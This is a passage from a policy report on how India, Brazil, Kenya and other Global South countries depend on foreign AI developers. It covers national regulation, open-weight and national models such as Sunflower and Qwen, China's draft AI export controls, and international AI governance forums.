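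ANI mentions three possible causes of a cut-off: a geopolitical dispute, an export control, and a developer's commercial decision. A contract can protect a ministry only against the last.

### The law in India, Brazil and Kenya

India has changed its position within a year. In November 2025, its IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which set out seven principles but no new legal duties. The following month, the government told parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It expected existing laws and sector regulators to deal with most risks. One result is TRAI's draft, which the regulator wrote to apply the guidelines to telecoms, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

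By July 2026, Krishnan thought that "probably the time has come" for a separate AI law (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Later that month he pointed out that the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulating AI, was now regulating access to some frontier models (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). The June export controls may therefore have influenced India's change of mind, though EconoTimes notes that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did not say what had prompted it.

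On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would cover AI safety, deepfakes, psychological risks and skills, and he wanted technology companies to bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. By 6 December, four weeks after that deadline, the paper had not appeared. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The explanation is plausible, because the announcements about weaknesses in encryption had come only days earlier, but waiting for the technology to settle could delay regulation for a long time.

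Since February 2026, India has required platforms such as X and Instagram to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. This requirement applies to Meta and Musk's company because both run social networks, but it does not govern how either company trains or tests its models.

Brazil has a much fuller proposal, a general AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 but that has not become law. It would give people the right to an explanation and a human review of important automated decisions, require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation.

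The bill then stalled in the Chamber. In June 2026, Motta said that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July, Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The government made the bill a priority for the end of the year, but there had still been no vote by 19 November (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming*, 2026).

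On 2 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to start on 23 December. The 2027 budget is among the main priorities (Grandi's *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026)). If the Chamber changes the Senate's text, the bill must go back to the Senate, so even a vote in December might not produce a law this year. A separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which includes audits for discrimination, had passed only one committee by June (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

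Kenya is at an earlier stage, with only a draft AI policy, and for now its data protection act does most of the work.

| | India | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules specific to AI | Voluntary guidelines, binding rules on AI-generated content | Bill passed by the Senate, not yet by the Chamber | Draft policy |
| Does data protection law cover foreign companies? | Yes, if they offer goods or services to people in India | Yes, if they serve people in Brazil or handle data collected there | Yes, if they handle the data of people in Kenya |
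| Highest data protection fine | 2.5 billion rupees (under $30 million) | 50 million reais per violation (about $9 million) | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) |
| Example of action against a foreign company | Order to X over Grok's sexual images, 2026 | Ban on Meta's AI training, 2024 | Suspension of Worldcoin, 2023 |

None of the three has a law in force that makes a foreign developer test a frontier model before release or report its failures to the national government.

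### What a large market can demand

Complying with a country's rules, like training a model, is largely a fixed cost. Suppose the necessary lawyers, tests and local staff cost $20 million a year. That is 20 cents per user in a country with 100 million users, but $20 per user in a country with one million. A developer that makes $5 a year from each user would accept the rules in the larger country and leave the smaller one. It would need at least four million users in a country to break even there.

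The calculation explains much of India's bargaining power, but it leaves out the value of future customers. OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan in late 2025, so it evidently thought the market was worth more than its immediate revenue. India can therefore ask for a lot before OpenAI would consider leaving. India's threat to block ChatGPT is less convincing, because a block would anger a very large number of voters.

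Kenya has less to bargain with. The maximum fine under its data protection act is five million shillings or 1% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about five million shillings every eighteen seconds. A fine that small gives a developer no financial reason to change anything.

Kenya has acted effectively against a company that needed to be there in person. In August 2023, the government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that was scanning Kenyans' eyes in return for cryptocurrency. The High Court later ordered the company to delete the data. The police could reach Worldcoin's staff, its scanning devices and the people queuing in Nairobi, but a chatbot can operate without any of these in the country.

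A large market may get a country into international discussions about AI, but it does not guarantee access to a model. India's cybersecurity agency waited months for Mythos. In October, Vaishnaw urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. India could plausibly join such a group, but Kenya would be left with principles that other countries had written.

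### Who benefits from European and American rules?

A small country might benefit from stricter rules elsewhere. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a change they make for European regulators can reach Kenya without any effort by its government. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. American pressure can work the same way, as it did with the stricter filter on Fable 5.

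A government can also read the documents that foreign laws make developers publish. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A Kenyan official can read these summaries, and the safety frameworks that California requires, without having to request them.

A company can easily limit legal rights and complaint procedures to one region. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to. The postponement did not cover Brazil, where Meta went ahead until the Brazilian data protection authority ordered it to stop in July.

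Incident reports mostly go only to the authorities that require them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. The definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health and does not say where the person must live. On a broad reading, a developer would have to tell the AI Office about a child who died in Kano because of its model's advice, but the act gives Nigeria's health ministry no right to see that report.

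California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law covers catastrophes and loss of control, so a series of late hospital admissions would not qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A foreign regulator may learn from the summary that something went wrong, but probably not which model was involved or whether hospitals in its country use it.

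The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Each company will choose and pay its own second-party auditor, which will answer first to that company. The US government set the deadline and may be able to press for the results. A regulator in Kenya or Brazil has no contract with the auditors and would have to ask the company for their findings.

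Users in these countries may still benefit if an auditor finds a fault and the developer fixes it in the model that everyone uses. But the auditors will presumably look for the dangers that matter most to the companies and to Washington, and they have little reason to test the model in Hausa unless told to.

### Do strict rules drive services away?

Developers and some officials warn that heavy regulation will make companies delay or withhold their products, and some companies have done so. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the European Union and Brazil until July. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there in response. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new image-capable model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and suspended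 some generative AI tools in Brazil after the order on training data.

Most of these interruptions were short. ChatGPT returned to Italy after about four weeks, with an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October 2024, less than three months after suspending the other tools. Many Italians and Brazilians would probably consider the better protection they gained a fair exchange for temporarily losing a service.

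Companies also make threats they do not carry out. Meta told a Nigerian court in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country because of a regulator's demands. It settled with the regulator that October and kept both services running.

These cases all come from large markets, where a company has good reason to return. A country with one million users could wait much longer, and its absence from a launch list would get little press coverage. The objection is therefore strongest for the countries with the least power to regulate.

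Light regulation does not guarantee access. Anthropic left Ethiopia, Mali and South Sudan off its list of supported countries until at least April 2026, though none was known for strict AI rules. If a company stays away because of security, cost or low demand, weaker laws will not bring it in.

Small countries can reduce the risk that developers will refuse to serve them by making their rules cheap to follow. Kenya could ask developers for a copy of the safety report they already send to EU regulators and the name of someone who handles complaints. A developer could not easily argue that these requirements made Kenya too expensive to serve.

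## Would open-weight and national models reduce dependence, and at what risk?

A government that cannot make a foreign developer keep a service running can use a model it controls. It can download an open-weight model and run it on local computers, or pay for a national model, which is often adapted from another developer's open weights.

### What a ministry gains by holding the weights

Suppose the Nigerian health ministry moves its symptom checker to an open-weight model on a computer in Abuja. An order like the American one of June 2026 could stop the ministry from downloading the next version, but nobody abroad could switch off the copy it already has. Parents' messages would stay in Nigeria, although the ministry itself would have to protect them from theft. It could also train the model further on the Hausa answers that nurses had corrected, including those that had confused convulsions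 with shivering.

Munga (2026) adds in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the user pays no fee for each request. The ministry would still pay for computers, electricity and staff. The hardware bill depends heavily on the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter normally takes up two bytes of memory, but engineers can round it to about half a byte with some loss of accuracy.

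The table applies this arithmetic to two large Chinese models and to two versions of Sunflower, a family of African-language models from the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Sunflower-32B | 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB |
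| Kimi K3 | over 2,000 billion | over 4,000 GB | over 1,000 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger. The compressed version of the smallest model is a 7.9 GB download and can run on a good gaming computer. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF* describes versions of a mid-sized model that need no dedicated AI chip. But Kimi K3 would need at least thirteen of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips just to hold the compressed weights.

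A ministry can therefore easily own the hardware for a small model, but would probably have to rent it for a large one. Small models can be very useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model runs on the phone. But the estimate that open-weight models are three to ten months behind the frontier comes from large models like Kimi, and a model that fits on a ministry's desktop computer is much further behind.

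### What still comes from abroad

The ministry would probably run its model on Nvidia chips. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* gives instructions for hardware that works with CUDA, Nvidia's software, and suggests a free chip on Google's Colab service for people who have none. Google could withdraw the free chip at any time. A chip that the ministry has bought will keep working even if the United States bans further sales, so the harm from an embargo would build up over years.

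Most developers get open weights from Hugging Face, an American company, so the ministry should keep its own copy of the weights. To get a better model later, it has to wait for a developer to publish its weights, and Alibaba has already kept at least one strong Qwen model for paying customers.

The original developer's training choices also stay in the weights. China Media Project, a research group, tested Sunflower, which Sunbird built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, by asking it political questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator, but were balanced on other subjects, including Taiwan's history. The test was small and some questions were deliberately provocative, but it suggests that adapting a model to a new language does not remove its political slant.

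One of the answers, about the pay of Ugandan members of parliament, had a different origin. Members set their own salaries and are among the best paid in the world, which angers many Ugandans. Alibaba's Qwen models freely mention the controversy, but Sunflower's answer attributed the high pay to the members' hard work. That slant must have come from the Ugandan training, perhaps by accident, because much of the available Luganda text may be official documents. Sunbird has worked with Uganda's government since 2023, and China Media Project worries that such models could help governments control what people read in languages that global companies neglect. Even if a national model makes a country less dependent on foreigners, it can make citizens more dependent on their own government for information.

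### How widely developers build on Qwen

Developers had published 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by August 2026, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. About 58,000 were derived from Meta's models, which many Chinese developers once built on. Developers added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, so at least a quarter of the Qwen derivatives are from 2026.

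Alibaba's own figures are higher. The company told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026, but Alibaba's count may include other download sites, so the figures may not be comparable. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

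These numbers are good evidence that developers like to build on Qwen, but poor evidence of how many public services depend on it, because a derivative may be a hospital's chatbot or a compressed copy that nobody uses. The counts are also worldwide. Munga reports that many developers in Africa have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but gives no number.

### What national and regional models have achieved

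Uganda has more than 40 languages, and Sunbird's chief executive expected large technology companies to ignore many of them because supporting them would be unprofitable. Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance launched Sunflower in October 2025 as "the ChatGPT for Uganda", for users such as farmers, students and nurses. *Sunflower* (2025), the paper on the models, reports that they understood 24 of 31 Ugandan languages better than any other model tested.

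Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* also reports that the largest version of its model translated more accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark Sunbird designed. Both rival models are now old, but the result still supports the paper's argument that a regional team can serve small languages better than a global company that starts with the most widely spoken ones.

Sunbird's 2026 preview model, built on Qwen3.5, covers 67 African languages. Sunbird rates the model's understanding as good in 24 of them, moderate in 17 and basic in 26. The table gives some of the model's translation scores, which measure how closely the letters in a translation match those in a human one. A perfect match scores 100.

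| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| French (for comparison) | 61 | 68 |
| Swahili | 66 | 68 |
| Luganda | 56 | 57 |
| Hausa | 53 | 59 |
| Amharic | 43 | 65 |
| Wolof | 29 | 38 |
| Dinka | 12 | 21 |

Scores for different languages are only roughly comparable, because some languages have longer words or use different scripts. The model generally reads these languages better than it writes them, so it might understand a Hausa-speaking parent's question but give a clumsy answer. Sunbird asks developers not to use the preview in live services, and to have a speaker check its output in the languages it handles less well, where few others would notice a mistake that sounds confident.

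Some of these projects have little money. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, in February 2026 with a budget of about $550,000, mostly from its own funds and the regional development bank CAF. That is less than 7% of $8 million, the lowest estimate for training a usable national model in Brazil or Mexico from scratch. The budget could pay for collecting regional text and adapting a model, but the team still needed an American company's computers and developed the first version on Amazon's cloud.

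Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code. Anyone can check what that model was trained on, which is impossible with Qwen. But few governments in the Global South own a supercomputer that could train such a model.

### Does this replace American companies with Chinese ones?

Munga argues that African developers who use Qwen are choosing a product, and would switch if American companies offered a better one. Sunbird switched to Google's open-weight Gemma for some of its newer work. Gemma's small models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which helps people who cannot read. Sunbird still uses Qwen too, including for its 67-language preview.

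Sunbird could change suppliers because it has its own tests and its own collection of text in Ugandan languages. When a better model appears, from any country, Sunbird can adapt it with the same material. A ministry that collects corrected Hausa answers could likewise reuse them with whichever model it picks, and they may be a better investment than the model itself.

According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese developers also began by building on a foreign model, Meta's Llama, while the United States was restricting their access to advanced chips. They later trained strong models of their own, so reliance on foreign weights can be temporary. But China had far more money, engineers and computing power than Uganda has.

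The risk is greater when a country uses a Chinese model as a service. China Media Project reports that in November 2025 Huawei and High-Flyer, the firm behind DeepSeek, began expanding DeepSeek's chatbot across Africa at a price 94% below the alternative. It also says that the Chinese government has access to the servers, but gives no evidence. The chatbot's users depend on its provider just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI.

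African countries also depended on China long before Qwen. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes Chinese packages of mobile networks, payment systems and surveillance technology. It reports that 52 African countries had signed agreements with China by March 2025, which led to engineering deals worth more than $700 billion over a decade. Replacing a national mobile network is much harder than replacing a model. A ministry adds little to this dependence if it runs Qwen on its own computers, but more if it rents a Chinese company's cloud to run it.

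### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The public comment period closed on 15 November, but exporters must already register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft restricts the technology of a large model if the model has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are above the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it but ranks in the top ten.

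The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it does not cover the published versions of all three models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is closed, so the exemption does not apply.

A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can therefore keep using it. Access to future open-weight models is less certain, because the exemption covers only what is already public. China's commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source releases, with approval almost as soon as the developer files, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). If the ministry keeps that promise, little would change in practice, but once developers have to file, the government can slow or refuse approval without designing a new system.

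In July, Chinese regulators considered a stricter policy than the October draft. They discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) whether to limit foreign downloads of model weights while letting foreigners use the models as services, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The American government also debated banning open weights this summer and decided against it, Mozilla reports.

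The draft does not restrict access through websites, apps or APIs. A bank in Nairobi could use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model in the bank's own data centre. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud in Kenya, it could get the licence automatically. The rules are therefore easiest on arrangements that leave a Chinese company in control. They also offer easier terms for joint projects between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, so a country's access could depend partly on its diplomacy.

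### The safety case for concentrated control

Many AI safety researchers would keep the most dangerous models with a few developers even if other countries became more dependent as a result. Their argument has three premises:

- Governments can supervise a few developers more closely than they can supervise thousands of people with copies of a model.
- A developer that runs the model itself can detect and stop misuse.
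- Dangerous abilities spread more slowly, so defenders have time to prepare.

If all three are true and the abilities are dangerous enough, concentrated control protects people in Kenya and Peru as well, although they have no say in it.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why supervising frontier AI looked feasible. Frontier training needs huge data centres, so few organisations can do it, and regulators can leave everyone else alone. Chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Before training finishes, the amount of computing power also gives regulators a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

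Kembery doubted that this would last, and events have supported that doubt. The dissertation calls publishing an expensive model's weights and training data "financial suicide" in the world that regulators assumed. Moonshot and Alibaba have since published the weights, though not the training data, of models with more than two trillion parameters. Cloutier and colleagues found that the two companies' models compete with the products American developers depend on for revenue.

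Training also keeps getting cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, the same ability would need about one part in 140 of the original computing power after five years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 13 months, which would mean a reduction of between 25-fold and about 2,500-fold over the same period. Even at the slow end, in 2031 many more organisations could train a model that only a few can afford to train today. Supervising a few developers therefore works at the frontier, but it does not keep a given ability within their control for long.

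For a regulator in Nairobi, the small number of developers makes the job no easier, because it cannot supervise any of them.

The evidence for monitoring is better. OpenAI could catch the group that tried to influence Ghana's election only because the group used ChatGPT. If the group had run Qwen on its own computer, neither OpenAI nor Alibaba would have had a record. Monitoring has limits. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and a banned user can switch to an open-weight model, though it will be weaker, at least for a time.

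The claim about delay depends mainly on how long that time lasts. For cyberattacks, where the argument matters most now, Barry found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November. But Mythos was an unusually large advance and may take longer to match. Anthropic's forecast implies that comparable models will arrive between December 2026 and June 2027.

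The lag could also shrink. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a lead of about 4.4 months. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such projections often fail, and Epoch AI's broader index showed no narrowing between late 2025 and 2026.

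Restriction therefore probably buys defenders somewhere between half a year and a year. That is valuable if they use it to repair their systems.

### The safety case against it

Opponents of concentrated control can also argue from safety, with premises of their own:

- When one company makes a mistake, it affects every user at once.
- Defenders outside the chosen group wait longer for the tools they need.
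- The people who bear the risk cannot hold the company to account.

Every customer in the world lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a weakness in its safeguards, but Anthropic could repair the safeguards for all of them at once. If researchers found a dangerous fault in Qwen, Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but it could not change the copies that others had downloaded. The owners of more than 150,000 derivatives would each have to decide whether to replace theirs. Because so many services are built on this one family of models, open release has concentrated this risk too. Control of frontier AI by a few companies is a good reason to want several independent developers, but a much weaker reason to want open weights.

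There is stronger evidence that outside defenders wait for access. India's cybersecurity agency waited up to seven months for Mythos, about as long as open-weight models usually take to catch up on cyber skills. For such a defender, requesting access may be no faster than waiting for an open-weight model. But the delay in access to Mythos also applied to attackers.

The accountability premise is the hardest to dispute. No law in India, Brazil or Kenya requires Anthropic to tell the national government why it withheld a model or which partners it chose. But Nigeria has no more say when Alibaba publishes a model than when Anthropic withholds one. If criminals used the published model to attack small lenders in Kano, the victims could not hold Alibaba to account either.

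Much of the disagreement depends on which model is being discussed. Nobody has a good safety reason to keep a nine-billion-parameter translation model from a clinic in Soroti. The case for caution is much stronger for a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software, because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. A developer could withhold such a model for a fixed period, brief defenders in many countries, and then publish it. The briefings are essential because countries without early access would otherwise get the model at the same time as attackers.

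### Do rules based on computing power make dependence worse?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American security policy for treating the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. Their main example is a rule from January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers. Trusted allies could buy advanced chips easily, rivals could not buy them at all, and most other countries had quotas. They argue that such rules hold back local innovation in the Global South and force countries there to rent services from richer ones.

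They also think the rules overlook harms that people in these countries already face, including face recognition that excludes people from services, automated over-policing and the surveillance of dissidents. None of these harms requires a frontier model. Ukraine's army, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip.

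Defenders of computing thresholds can reply that a high threshold protects small developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold for training at 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure that China's draft uses. Suppose Brazil spent $14 million, the upper estimate for a national model, entirely on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour. That would buy seven million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the total would be about 10²⁵, a tenth of the threshold, so a rule of this kind would not push Brazil towards a foreign service.

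Chip quotas, by contrast, can affect any buyer. But only a very tight quota would stop Brazil's project, which would need about a thousand chips for ten months. The American government also announced within four months that it would withdraw the tier system. Gupta and Reddie are right that the system rationed access by alliance rather than by evidence of danger, but it did not last long enough to show how much dependence it would have caused. Price is probably the bigger obstacle for now, because Latam-GPT's whole budget would buy about 275,000 chip-hours at the same rate, 4% of what the Brazilian project would use.

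Their evidence about small models also complicates the case for open weights. If modest systems can do serious harm, a computing threshold misses some dangerous open-weight models, and regulators have a reason to control more models. Gupta and Reddie would instead measure what a system can do. China's draft partly takes that approach. One of its tests for AI agents is whether an agent can split a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of them.

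The criticism about everyday harms is correct, but a computing threshold was never meant to deal with them. A face recognition system can cause people to be wrongly stopped in the street however little computing power went into it, and the court in Buenos Aires struck down the city's system without any rule about chips. A threshold does harm here only if it takes officials' attention and staff away from such systems. That may well happen in Washington, where industry and security agencies have the most influence over the agenda, but a Kenyan regulator can write rules for face recognition whatever the Americans decide about thresholds.

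## Do international bodies give these countries a say?

Suppose a developer plans to release a powerful model in March, but Kenya's government thinks its banks need until June to prepare. A seat in an international body would let Kenya's delegates object, and a vote would count towards a decision. With access to information, the central bank could learn what the model can do. Only a power to delay would hold the release back until June. A government can have one of these without the others. An intelligence relationship let Britain learn of the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, but gave it no vote on what to do about them.

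None of the five forums below can delay a release, and there is no public evidence that any of them has influenced one.

| Forum | Who has a seat | Who decides, and on what | What members can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts, on their own report | Published research, summarised each year |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member state | Nobody votes | Other governments' positions |
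| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Governments and companies that India invited | Each one, on whether to sign | Usage findings that companies promised to publish |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | The members, on the organisation's work | Policy exchanges and training |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | G20 members, by consensus | Developers' incident reports, if the G20 agrees |

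### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and may not prescribe policy. The panel wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Such a report is useful to a ministry without its own specialists, but the panel has no right to see a developer's unpublished tests.

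Governments in the Global South had a vote on who would sit on the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote did not require American developers to change anything.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It is the first forum with a UN General Assembly mandate where every government can discuss AI governance. It meets again in May 2027, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 within five months in 2026, so a yearly meeting cannot respond to individual releases.

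The statements in Geneva differed on human rights. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! finds more agreement on access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access, and suggests this theme could produce real commitments.

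Access is probably easier to agree on because the two leading countries can support it without giving up control. At the dialogue, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). American companies can sell more subscriptions and Chinese companies can publish more model weights while still deciding what to release and when.

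A binding agreement looks distant. In an analysis of China's rival organisation, the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) points out that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI and that governments are not discussing a treaty to regulate it.

### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, after Britain, South Korea and France had led earlier summits. The governments' declaration was not binding. Developers promised to publish findings on how people use their AI and to improve their tests across languages and local uses. Both promises respond to real complaints from the Global South, but a developer could arguably keep the first by publishing a single worldwide chart, which wouldn't show how people use AI in Kenya, for example.

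As host, India had more influence over the agenda than any other government in the region. This influence gave it no right to access the models, as its long wait for Mythos later that year showed.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

On 17 June 2026, while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners", China's foreign minister invited every country to join a new AI organisation, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

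By August, WAICO had 37 members, which SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists by region. Five are China, Russia and three European countries, and the other 32 are in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. Those 32 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Mexico.

WAICO gives each member one vote, so Lesotho's vote counts as much as China's. Its Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present. At least two-thirds of the 38 members, or 26, must attend, so 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision.

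The organisation's functions limit what its members can decide by vote. Magliveras lists functions that include training, matching AI suppliers with buyers, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source development. None of them lets the Council tell Alibaba or Moonshot when to publish a model. China could also supply most of the technology that members vote on, even if their votes are equal. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape the organisation's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

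Members fund the organisation according to a scale, borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, that takes account of how poor a country is. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. This means AI developers could help fund a body that discusses rules for them.

The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. In November, China's foreign ministry said that the country's legislature had ratified it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). If no other member had ratified it by then, two more ratifications would let WAICO start work with three members, two of which could hold a meeting and take decisions for it.

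### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and the leaders will meet in that city on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

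- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second aim could help a country like Kenya most. Today, European and Californian laws require developers to report incidents to European and Californian authorities. But Britain has not said whether "governments" means every government or only those that already regulate developers.

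Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa belong to the G20. The African Union joined in 2023, with one delegation representing its 55 member countries. Membership does not guarantee an invitation to summits. In November 2025, President Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States can block any agreement it dislikes. Brazil or India could also block a declaration, but that would not stop a company from releasing an AI model.

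Before the Miami meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The Prime Minister's Office names the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the people Burnham consulted, but no leader from the Global South. Other governments have a year to change the text, though they will start from a British draft.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help sooner than the Compact. A Kenyan team, for example, could learn how to test models from experienced testers. But the team would not gain early access to models, which Britain briefly lost in September at Washington's request.

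### Counting seats

In their January 2026 paper, Okolo and Raji measure representation by listing the countries that signed an agreement, joined a body or helped to draft a text. Most of their data end in July 2025, before the UN panel, the New Delhi summit and WAICO.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. Sixteen countries had signed it by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority. But Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, so counting only signatories would miss Latin America's involvement. Their participation doesn't show whether any of them got a clause changed.

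Nine Global Majority countries follow the OECD's AI principles, but only four of them, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, are OECD members and can vote on its decisions. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay follow the principles without a vote. Okolo and Raji object to this kind of inclusion, in which governments sign agreements after others have drafted them.

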